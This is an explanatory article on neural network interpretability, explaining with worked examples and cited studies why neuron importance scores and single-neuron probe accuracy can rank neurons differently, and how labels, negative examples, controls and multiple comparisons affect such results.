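# When neuron importance rankings and probe accuracy disagree

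## Neurons, importance scores and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. A language model, for instance, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes thousands of numbers for each token in each of its layers. A neuron is one fixed position among these numbers, and its activation is the value there for a particular input. Training determines what the network computes, and nobody assigns meanings to neurons in advance, so researchers look for neurons whose activations vary with some recognisable property of the input, such as whether the text is French.

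A concept is a property that people can label as present or absent. To find the neurons that matter to a concept, researchers commonly score every neuron for importance and rank the neurons by score. They may also measure how well individual neurons predict the concept. The two methods can identify different neurons even when neither measurement contains a mistake.

In a hypothetical set of a few thousand texts, half are French. A noisy neuron has an average activation of 6 on the French texts and 2 on the others, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. A steady neuron averages 0.5 on the French texts and 0.1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A score that compares averages ranks the noisy neuron far higher, because the difference between its averages is ten times as large. But a probe could also use one neuron alone to predict whether a text is French,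 with a threshold halfway between that neuron's two averages. If the activations are normally distributed, this probe is right for about 60% of the texts with the noisy neuron, not much better than chance, and about 98% with the steady one.

The calculation doesn't show how the network uses either neuron, so it can't establish that the steady one is the real French neuron. Later layers multiply each activation by learned weights. A change of 0.4 can therefore affect the output more than a change of 4, or neither change may have any effect.

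### Activations, labels and probes

Studies define neurons differently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) counts only values inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and takes them just after the network applies a nonlinear function to each one. By that count, the smallest model in the study, Pythia 70M, has 12,288 neurons and the largest, Pythia 6.9B, has 524,288. Other researchers use the word for any single dimension of a layer's output or of an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. An MLP value is more likely to be meaningful by itself, because the nonlinear function acts on each value separately. Elsewhere in the network, one could in principle rotate all the axes, adjust the next layer to match, and get the same outputs from an entirely different set of "neurons".

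A researcher needs labeled examples to study a concept. To study languages, Gurnee and colleagues took 28,084 excerpts from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each about 512 tokens long, in nine languages. For the concept "this text is French", the French excerpts are the positive examples and the rest are the negative ones. The researchers ran each excerpt through the model, recorded the activations and averaged them over the excerpt's tokens. The result is in effect a table with a row for each excerpt, a column for each neuron and a column for the label. Labels can also apply to a single word or phrase. For the concept "social security", the team's positive examples were short passages ending in that phrase, and the negative examples were passages in which only one of the two words appeared in its place.

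A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from the activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of n neurons, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights and b so that the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The probe's input can be a whole layer, a few neurons or just one. With one neuron, the probe does little more than set a threshold between high and low activations, as in the example of the two neurons.

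With thousands of neurons as input, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training examples. Researchers therefore measure its accuracy only on held-out data, examples not used in training. They train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the model would produce the same text without it.

A ranking requires only one number per neuron. That number may be the difference between two averages, the neuron's weight in a probe that uses many neurons, or the held-out accuracy of a probe that uses only that neuron. Much of the confusion starts because people call all three "importance".

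### Three questions behind one word

Saying that a neuron is important to a concept may mean that its activity is associated with the concept, that it alone predicts the concept, or that the model uses it for the concept.

Association is the weakest of these claims. It requires only that the activation tends to differ when the concept is present. The noisy neuron easily meets this requirement, because its difference of 4 over a few thousand texts is too large to attribute to chance. Prediction is a stronger claim, because the neuron has to indicate correctly whether the concept is present in individual texts that weren't used to select it. The steady neuron passes this test, and the noisy one nearly fails.

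Recorded activity alone cannot show whether a model uses a neuron. To test this, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model is running and observe what happens to the output. The most common method is ablation, which fixes the activation at a set value such as zero. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that respond to French. In Pythia 70M, ablating one such neuron raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by an average of 8% on French text and barely changed it on other languages. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. A neuron that detects French well may therefore matter a great deal in one model and very little in a larger model from the same family.

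Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that responded to facts about people, such as a person's gender or occupation. Ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to state the facts. They suggested that the model may have computed the fact earlier, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons may do the same job and compensate for the ablated one.

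Later work suggests that neurons can compensate for one another when one is removed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six did a lot. For example, the model's first choice after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". If ablating a single neuron changes nothing, that is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is idle.

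A dimension can also rank high in importance but predict poorly. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) reports a search for the attention-head dimensions whose ablation had the greatest effect. In one of the models, the top-ranked dimension predicted no better than a randomly chosen one, even though the head as a whole was a good detector. The most likely explanation is that the information was spread across the head and no single dimension was clearly the most important.

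### How researchers noticed the problem

Early probing studies rarely looked at single neurons. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to about 2015, when researchers began to predict grammatical and semantic properties from whole word representations. A successful probe showed that the representations contained the information, but according to Belinkov, early work largely took for granted that the original model used it.

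*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) extended probing to individual neurons. They studied recurrent translation systems and language models, which were then common, and counted each dimension of the hidden state as a neuron. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word and ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their probe weights. Some neurons responded to recognisable groups of words. The ten words that activated one neuron most strongly were nine names of months and "presidential", and another neuron responded to "no", "not", "nothing" and similar words.

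Dalvi and colleagues also tested whether the translation system depended on the neurons they had identified with probes. It did to some extent, but removing neurons in the order of the probe's ranking hurt translation less than removing those that most closely matched neurons in separately trained networks. This early work already showed a gap between how well neurons predict a grammatical property and how much they matter to the model, but no paper focused on that gap until a few years later.

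*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) first criticized the usual way of testing rankings, which was to give the top neurons to the same probe that had ranked them and use its accuracy to judge the ranking. That accuracy depends on both how well the neurons were chosen and how strong the probe is. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by also giving each probe the rankings that other methods had produced. In some cases, a probe using a reversed ranking was more accurate than another probe using its own best ranking.

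They also objected that the field had been measuring encoded information, which a probe can read out of the activations, and neglecting used information, which changes the model's output when someone alters it. They ran experiments on multilingual models, treating each of the 768 dimensions of a word's representation as a neuron. Ranking neurons by the plain difference between averages usually did worse than the other rankings in probing tests, but it tended to select neurons that the model used. So it is worth checking whether the model uses the noisy neuron in the example before discarding it.

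Interest in single neurons later declined because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to learned alternatives, mainly sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. Interest in single neurons has since partly revived. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when the rest were fixed at their average values. This set of neurons is about as compact as the equivalent set of sparse autoencoder features.

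Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used probe weights to select MLP neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer). They selected less than 0.1% of all neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, these neurons identified hallucinations on a set of trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection with stricter labels and again found neurons that predicted hallucination. But when they refitted the probe in a way that shares weight among neurons with similar activity, at most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked at the top again, and on one of three question sets none did. Because the prediction held up but the selection of neurons did not, Cavus and colleagues want researchers to judge detection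 and localization separately.

### Detecting, editing and explaining

How much this matters depends on what someone wants the neuron for. Accurate prediction is enough for someone who only wants to detect a concept. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that flag prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. They take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations, and they can work as a filter whether or not Gemini itself relies on those activations. However, probes trained on short prompts failed to predict accurately on very long ones.

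Editing a model requires more than evidence that a neuron predicts a concept. Changing a neuron that merely reacts to the concept will do nothing useful, and changing one that also serves other purposes may do harm. Gao and colleagues tested their neurons by multiplying the activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions. Cavus and colleagues found a much smaller effect on factual accuracy, and silencing the neurons that predicted false answers made accuracy slightly worse. In Gemma 3 4B, silencing these hallucination neurons lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

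An explanation of a neuron has to meet the strictest standard because it is a claim about what the neuron does in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes should only be used to suggest hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neuron for the word "blue" to illustrate what full evidence would look like. The neuron's activation is high whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing it pushes the model's output towards or away from things related to blue. The French neuron in Pythia 70M comes fairly close to meeting this standard, but the neurons that respond to people's occupations do not, judging by the results of ablating them one at a time.

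## Preparing the labels, negative examples and controls

No scoring method can correct for mistakes in choosing the examples. A ranking and an accuracy score can disagree just because the researcher computed them on different examples. They can also agree and both be wrong if the examples test a different concept from the one in the label.

### Negative examples

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negatives define the concept as much as the positives do. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the positives are politicians' names. If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them will be people's names, so a neuron that responds to any person will look like a politician neuron. Using other people's names as negatives rules out that neuron, but not one that responds to all political content. That neuron would also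 fire on "The Democratic Party", but the dataset contains no such phrase to reveal this.

Suppose the concept is politicians' names. One neuron has an activation of 5 on every person's name, another has an activation of 1 on politicians' names only, and both are at 0 otherwise. If the negative examples contain no names, both neurons predict the concept perfectly, and the mean difference (the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent) ranks the person neuron first, by 5 to 1. If the negatives are other people's names, the person neuron has a mean difference of 0 and is right half the time, while the politician neuron is still perfect. Someone who ranks neurons on the first dataset and measures accuracy on the second will find that the top-ranked neuron does no better than chance.

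The usual remedy is to make the negatives resemble the positives in everything but the concept. For verb tense, Gurnee and colleagues used only other verbs as negatives. Antverg and Belinkov left out words that lack the attribute altogether, so "pizza" never appears in a test of grammatical gender. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) is looser and counts every input with a different label as a negative. The other concepts in the dataset therefore partly determine what its neurons appear to detect.

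*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) looks for MLP neurons in a code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, that respond to elements of Python such as the "for" loop. The negative examples contain the same word in another role, such as in a comment or string, so subtracting the neurons' responses to them removes the response to the word itself. A program generated the surrounding code at the rates found in real Python files.

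Even so, changing the proportions of the surrounding code moved the results a median of 2.34 times as far as drawing a new set of prompts did. Wilam also divided each neuron's response by its normal spread at that kind of position in the code. Defining the kinds of position more coarsely changed which neurons made the top 5%, with a median overlap of between 73% and 87%. Two careful researchers could therefore easily name different neurons if they defined the kinds of position differently.

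### The arXiv title neuron

Negative examples can also fail because the revealing ones are too rare. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the titles of papers on arXiv, an archive of scientific preprints. They took the first 1,024 tokens of each paper, used the title tokens as positives and sampled negatives at random from the remaining tokens.

One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 on this data. F1 combines precision (the share of a neuron's firings where the concept is present) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences where the neuron fires), and a perfect score is 1. But when the researchers counted the activations instead of comparing the distributions for the two classes, they found that fewer than half were on titles and the rest were on section titles. The neuron apparently responds to headings in general.

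A hypothetical example shows how misleading an F1 score can be. Suppose a million tokens include 1,000 in titles and 1,500 in section headings, and a neuron fires on all of these and no others. A dataset of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 other tokens chosen at random will contain one or two heading tokens on average, so the neuron will make only one or two mistakes. Its F1 score will be about 0.999, even though 60% of the tokens it fires on in the full text are in section headings.

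A larger random sample wouldn't help, because headings would make up the same tiny share of it. The mean difference wouldn't reveal the problem either, since one or two heading tokens barely raise the average of 1,000 negatives. The neuron would do well on both the ranking and probe accuracy, so their agreement is no evidence that the label is right. Checking the label requires deliberately adding section headings to the negatives, or examining what else makes the neuron fire in ordinary text.

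### Averaging over a text

Averaging a neuron's activations over a whole text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for languages, hides which tokens produced the average. A neuron that fires only on French nouns and one that fires only on French verbs both have higher averages on French text, so either could be mistaken for a neuron that responds to French in general. Gurnee and colleagues ruled this out for their language neurons by also recording the activation on every token.

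Averaging also favours weak, steady activity over strong, brief activity. In a text of 512 tokens, a neuron whose activation is 20 on five tokens and zero on the rest averages about 0.2, so it ranks below a neuron that stays at 0.5 throughout. Ranking by each neuron's maximum would reverse the order, since the maxima are 20 and 0.5.

The maximum also has a weakness, because a single outlier can determine it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared several options for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The maximum worked best for social and governance, and the last token's activation for environmental. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, because harmful content may occupy only a small part of a long prompt.

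A neuron that classifies single tokens poorly can classify whole texts very well. Suppose the noisy neuron from the earlier example had averages of 6 and 2 and a standard deviation of 8 across single tokens. It would classify about 60% of tokens correctly. Averaging 512 independent tokens would divide the standard deviation by about 23, to 0.35, and the neuron would then classify nearly every text correctly. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a neuron can still have a high score computed on averaged texts and a low accuracy computed on single tokens.

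### Class balance

About one in nine excerpts in the language dataset is French, so a probe that always answers "not French" is right 89% of the time. With these proportions and the noisy neuron's original whole-text figures, the best threshold almost never predicts French, and the neuron's accuracy rises from 60% to 89%. The steady neuron's accuracy rises only from 98% to 99%, so the imbalance hides most of the difference between a nearly useless neuron and a very good one. The mean difference stays the same because it doesn't depend on how many examples each class has.

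Gurnee and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight when they trained their probes, so a mistake on a French excerpt counted about eight times as much as a mistake on a non-French one. Researchers can also sample equal numbers from each class, so that guessing scores 50%. Neither step changes how common the concept is in real text, where a probe for a rare concept can produce many false positives, so the choice of metric still matters.

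### Controls

Guessing is usually too easy a standard, because a probe can beat it for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as memorization. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for memorization in probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model of that period. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize each word's tag.

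A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is its control-task selectivity. A small neural network probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Later papers criticized the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike real language because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialized model. Selectivity therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity.

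Random labels work best when they preserve the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the worry was that success rates varied with position, so a probe could do well by working out the position alone. The control shuffled the labels only among examples at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.)

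A probe trained on only one neuron can hardly memorize a vocabulary, so the comparison with other neurons matters more. In the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the neuron with the largest mean difference had an average F1 score of 0.832, against 0.573 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.755. The scores therefore depend on which neurons the probe uses. These gaps may understate the advantage over neurons drawn from the whole layer, because the team kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer before training probes, and probably drew the random neurons from that group.

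A concept might be as easy to read from arbitrary mixtures of neurons as from single neurons, so beating random neurons isn't enough to show that single neurons are special. A random-basis baseline tests for this. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which turned each column of the table into a random mixture of all the layer's neurons. They then searched the mixtures for the best predictors of compound words such as "social security", as they had searched the neurons. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, the 50 best neurons predicted better than the 50 best mixtures, which rules out the claim that any set of axes would work equally well.

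None of these controls shows that the model learned the concept in training, because some information is already present in the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested probes for positive and negative film reviews on the language model BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies.

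Wilam shows why shuffled labels can't replace a test on an untrained network. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50%, as expected. But with the real labels, probes reading the MLP neurons of an untrained network had a median accuracy of 80%.

### The best of 10,000 useless neurons

Searching many neurons creates a problem even when each probe is too simple to memorize anything. Suppose a neuron has no relation to the concept, and a researcher tests it on 100 balanced examples. It is right about half the time, with a standard deviation of

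√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

An accuracy of 0.65 would be three standard deviations above chance, which looks convincing for one neuron chosen in advance. But among 10,000 independent useless neurons, about 18 will score 0.65 or more by luck. The best of them will typically be 3.85 standard deviations above chance:

0.5 + 3.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.69

Among Pythia 6.9B's half a million neurons, the best useless neuron would score about 0.73. Real neurons are often correlated, which effectively reduces the number of independent attempts and makes the best score somewhat lower. Using more examples lowers this score much further. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the best of 10,000 useless neurons scores only about 0.52.

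If we add one neuron that really does predict the concept with 65% accuracy, it will score below 69% on the same 100 examples about three times in four, so a useless neuron will often rank above it. On 100 new examples, the useless neuron's accuracy falls back to about 50%, while the predictive neuron's stays near 65%. The ranking and the new accuracy would seem to conflict to someone who didn't expect this.

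Held-out data doesn't prevent the problem if the researcher also uses it to choose the neuron. Researchers often fit a threshold for each neuron on training data, measure every neuron's accuracy on held-out data and report the highest. Each accuracy is an unbiased estimate for its own neuron, but the highest is biased upwards because the researcher picked it for being high. The solution is to test the chosen neuron on a third set of examples that nobody uses until the choice is final.

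Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured this bias in Mistral-7B for whole attention heads instead of single neurons. Each head's score was the correlation between how its activations arrange demographic groups and how differently those groups answer surveys. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head scored 0.74, but only 0.59 to 0.63 when Robbani used separate data to choose the head and to score it. For race and religion, the score fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the chosen head changed from one split of the data to the next.

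Researchers can also estimate what results chance would produce by shuffling the labels many times. They need to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a paper on machine learning in general, tested this on data with no real effect. With eight candidate models, shuffling only after choosing the best one gave false positives 24% of the time. Repeating the choice in every shuffle reduced that to 4%. A search over neurons has thousands of candidates, so shuffling only after the search is likely to produce even more false positives.

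### What to fix before comparing scores

- The concept, the closest alternatives to it, and negative examples of each alternative, including rare ones such as section headings.
- One set of examples for both the ranking and the accuracy, with the same class proportions and weights.
- Whether an example is a token or a text, and how to combine activations if it is a text.
- Separate data for fitting the probes, choosing the neurons and reporting the result, with all the excerpts from one document on the same side of each split.
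- The controls, with the full search over neurons repeated in each one.

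## Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest neuron scores compare one neuron's activations with the labels, without using any other neuron. These scores can rank neurons very differently even on the same data, because some measure how far apart the two classes are on average, while others measure how reliably a rule can tell them apart.

### Scores based on averages

Let μ₁ be a neuron's average activation on the positive examples and μ₀ its average on the negative ones. The mean difference is

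m = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers usually rank neurons by the absolute value of m, so that a neuron whose activation drops when the concept is present can rank as high as one whose activation rises. A paper's code is worth checking on this point, because the text can be inconsistent. Gurnee and colleagues describe an absolute difference in their main text, but the formula in their appendix keeps the sign, which would put neurons whose activation drops at the bottom. For a concept with several values, such as masculine, feminine and neuter, Antverg and Belinkov add up the absolute differences for all pairs of values.

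The mean difference depends on the neuron's scale but not on how much its activation varies within each class. In many networks, doubling a neuron's activation and halving the weights that multiply it would double the mean difference without changing any output.

The standardized difference removes the scale by dividing by σ, the neuron's standard deviation within each class:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

If the two classes have different spreads, σ is the square root of the weighted average of their variances, with weights given by class size. Two neurons with the same d can have distributions of very different shapes.

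The point-biserial correlation, r, is the ordinary correlation between the activation and a label coded as 1 or 0. Suppose a share p of the examples is positive. The covariance between activation and label is p(1 − p)m, and the label's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The activation's total variance is σ² + p(1 − p)m², because the gap between the classes adds to the spread within them. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

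r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

On one dataset with one label, p is the same for every neuron, so r and d produce the same ranking. The rankings can differ when someone compares neurons for different concepts, because p then varies. *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006), a paper for psychologists, gives the example of a d of 0.8, which corresponds to an r of 0.37 if the classes are equal in size but only 0.11 if one class makes up 2% of the examples.

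The F-statistic divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them. With two classes and N examples, it is

F = (N − 2) p(1 − p) d²

This again gives the same ranking as the size of d. But F also grows with the number of examples, so a large value may only mean that the dataset is large. In a dataset like the European Parliament one, with 28,084 excerpts, a ninth of them French, a neuron with a d of 0.1 would have an F of about 28. Chance alone would almost never produce an F that large, yet classifying equal numbers of French and other excerpts by that neuron would be right only about 52% of the time.

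### Scores based on predictions

Single-neuron accuracy measures prediction directly, but somebody has to choose the threshold. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, used a rule that requires no fitting. They set the threshold at the neuron's average activation over the training data, predicted the positive class whenever the activation was higher, and measured the accuracy on held-out data. The score was

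max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

so a neuron that was wrong 90% of the time scored 0.9, because reversing its predictions would make it right 90% of the time.

The team applied this to MLP neurons in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They read the activations at a soft prompt, a few artificial tokens they had trained to make the otherwise unchanged model perform a task. On two sentiment datasets, the best single neuron scored about 92%, about the same as the whole model with its trained prompt. When they instead used each neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the text, hardly any neurons predicted that well.

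The score is biased slightly upward because it can't fall below 0.5. On 100 balanced examples, a useless neuron would average about 0.54 instead of 0.50. Wang and colleagues also used the best prompt token for each neuron, which raises a useless neuron's score further. They repeated the procedure with five separately trained prompts and averaged the results, which favours neurons that predict well with every prompt.

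AUC doesn't require a threshold. It depends only on the order of the activations, and a tie between a positive and a negative example counts as half. But it assumes that a higher activation always makes the concept more likely, or always makes it less likely.

Mutual information drops that assumption too. It measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = H(label) − H(label | activation)

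H is entropy, measured in bits. A balanced label has an entropy of one bit, so the score runs from 0 for a neuron that carries no information about the label to 1 for a neuron that determines it. A high score doesn't show what rule would recover the label, or whether that rule is simple. Mutual information is also harder to compute than the other scores, because it depends on the whole distribution of activations. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring examples.

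### When the scores must agree

If a neuron's activations are normally distributed within each class, with the same standard deviation σ, then d determines all the other scores except the mean difference. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

To find the AUC, draw one positive and one negative example. The difference between their activations is also normal, with an average of μ₁ − μ₀ and a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ². The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

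AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

The R Documentation manual page *AUC {psych}* gives the same relation solved for d′, as d′ = √2 × z(AUC), where z is the inverse of Φ.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. The best threshold is halfway between μ₀ and μ₁, where the two bell curves cross. Moving it would lose more correct answers in one class than it gained in the other. The halfway point is d/2 standard deviations from each average, so the neuron is right for the same share of each class:

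best balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

For the correlation, balanced classes mean that p = ½ and 1/(p(1 − p)) = 4, so

r = d / √(d² + 4)

All three increase with d. If every neuron in a layer fitted this description, d, r, F, AUC, mutual information and single-neuron accuracy would all rank the neurons the same way. Only the mean difference could rank them differently, because it leaves out σ, as happened with the noisy and steady French neurons, whose d values were 0.5 and 4.

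### Four neurons, several rankings

Real neurons needn't be normal or have equal spreads. Consider four hypothetical neurons on a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative examples:

- Neuron A is normal, with averages of 0 on negatives and 4 on positives and a standard deviation of 8.
- Neuron B is normal, with averages of 0 and 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.
- Neuron C has an activation of 50 on 10% of the positives and 0 on everything else.
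- Neuron D is at 0 on every negative. On positives, it is at +3 half the time and −3 half the time.

| Neuron | Mean difference | d | r | AUC | Best accuracy with one threshold | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| C | 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

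The mean difference ranks the neurons C, A, B, D. Accuracy ranks them B, D, A, C, which moves C from first to last. Mutual information gives a third order, D, B, C, A.

The formulas for normally distributed classes give all of A's and B's scores except mutual information, which must be computed numerically. C fires only when the concept is present, and on only 10% of positives, so its mean on positives is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Any threshold between 0 and 50 classifies 10% of positives and all negatives correctly, for an accuracy of (0.10 + 1.00)/2 = 0.55.

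D's two values on positives cancel out, so m, d and r are all zero. Its AUC is 0.50 because a random positive is above a random negative half the time and below it the other half. A single threshold at 1.5 still classifies the positives at +3 and all the negatives correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75. Two thresholds classify every example correctly if the concept is marked present when the activation is above 1.5 or below −1.5, and absent otherwise.

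That doesn't necessarily make D the best neuron for the concept. The next layer multiplies D's activation by a weight, so the two halves of the positive examples push that layer's inputs in opposite directions. If D were at +3 on formal French and −3 on informal French, French could still be decoded perfectly from its activation, but it would be more natural to call D a formality neuron that is inactive outside French.

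### What standardizing fixes

Dividing by the standard deviation resolves the conflict between A and B. A's mean difference is almost seven times B's, but its standard deviation is 40 times as large, so B has a much higher d.

It only just fixes C's position. For a neuron that is either at 0 or at a fixed height, and fires on a share q of the positives and no negatives, the height cancels out:

d = √(2q / (1 − q))

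At q = 0.10, C's d is 0.47, slightly below A's 0.50. If C fired on 12% of positives, its d would be 0.52 and it would rank above A, although its accuracy would be only 0.56 against A's 0.60. So even after standardizing, a neuron that fires rarely but strongly can rank above a more accurate one.

Heavy tails can also give a good neuron a low d. Suppose B is unchanged on 99% of texts but jumps to 50 on a random 1% of each class, for reasons unrelated to the concept. Its standard deviation rises from 0.2 to about 5, and d falls from 3 to 0.12, below both A and C. But a threshold at 0.3 still classifies 93% of texts correctly, and the AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. Smithson, in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*, describes AUC as robust to outliers and notes that several authors have recommended it as a measure of effect size. Any transformation that preserves the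 order of the activations, such as capping B at 2 while keeping the capped values in order, leaves the AUC unchanged.

An accuracy score can underrate the same neuron if its threshold depends on averages. The outliers raise B's overall average to 0.8, which is above most of its activations on positives. With the threshold that Wang and colleagues used, B's accuracy would fall to 58%. Unequal classes cause a similar problem. If only one text in nine were positive, the original B would have an average of 0.07, close to the middle of its values on negatives, and its accuracy with that threshold would be 67%. A threshold fitted to the training data is worth trying before concluding that a highly ranked neuron predicts poorly.

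Some of the same researchers later used correlation instead of accuracy. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranked MLP neurons in a small Qwen 1.5 model by the absolute correlation between their activations on a soft prompt and another quantity. This quantity doesn't have to be a yes-or-no label, which is an advantage of correlation. When the team used the model's loss on arithmetic questions as the quantity, they examined the ten questions with the lowest activation on one selected neuron. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to pick the right answer from the choices, a shortcut nobody had labelled in advance.

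Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a strict generalization of the earlier one, because the quantity can also be a label coded as 0 or 1. But the two scores aren't interchangeable. D has a correlation of zero and an accuracy of 0.75, and a few outliers can badly distort a correlation. A correlation can also suggest that a neuron separates two classes better than it does. In a test of whether neurons distinguish one type of misleading sentence pair from others, the ten highest-ranked neurons had correlations of at least about 0.43. If the classes were normal and equal in size, a correlation of 0.43 would mean a Cohen's d of 0.95 and an accuracy of only 68%.

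Rescaling does not help with D, because its mean difference is zero. A researcher who suspects there are neurons like D can rank neurons by mutual information, fit a rule with two thresholds, or plot the activations for each class. More flexible rules are more likely to fit noise, so they need more held-out data.

### Neurons that go quiet

Another common approach is to count how often a neuron fires. Researchers looking for language neurons often use LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy, which dates from 2024. For each neuron and each language k, they find rₖ, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum, so that the results r̃ₖ add up to 1, and compute

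LAPE = −Σ r̃ₖ log r̃ₖ

A low value means that the firing is concentrated in a few languages, and researchers select the neurons with the lowest values.

Suppose there are seven languages, and one neuron is positive on 90% of French tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the others. Its LAPE is 1.39, well below the maximum of 1.95. Another neuron is positive on 10% of English tokens and 90% of tokens in each of the others. It distinguishes English just as well as the first distinguishes French, but its LAPE is 1.85, so by this measure it appears almost unrelated to language.

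*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many English neurons are of this second kind. The researchers replaced the count of positive activations with a comparison of whole distributions. For each pair of languages k and k′, they measured how much the neuron's two distributions overlap:

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the density of activation v in language k. S is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this largest overlap is low enough, the neuron counts as a language neuron for the smaller group.

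When two classes are equally common, the overlap S determines the best accuracy possible from one neuron's activation. The best rule picks the class with the higher density at the observed activation, and it may use any number of thresholds. It is wrong on a share S/2 of examples, so its accuracy is 1 − S/2. This is 0.93 for B and 1 for D, whose distributions don't overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cutoff for S was about 0.40, so this rule, applied to a selected neuron, could distinguish any language in one group from any in the other on at least 80% of single tokens.

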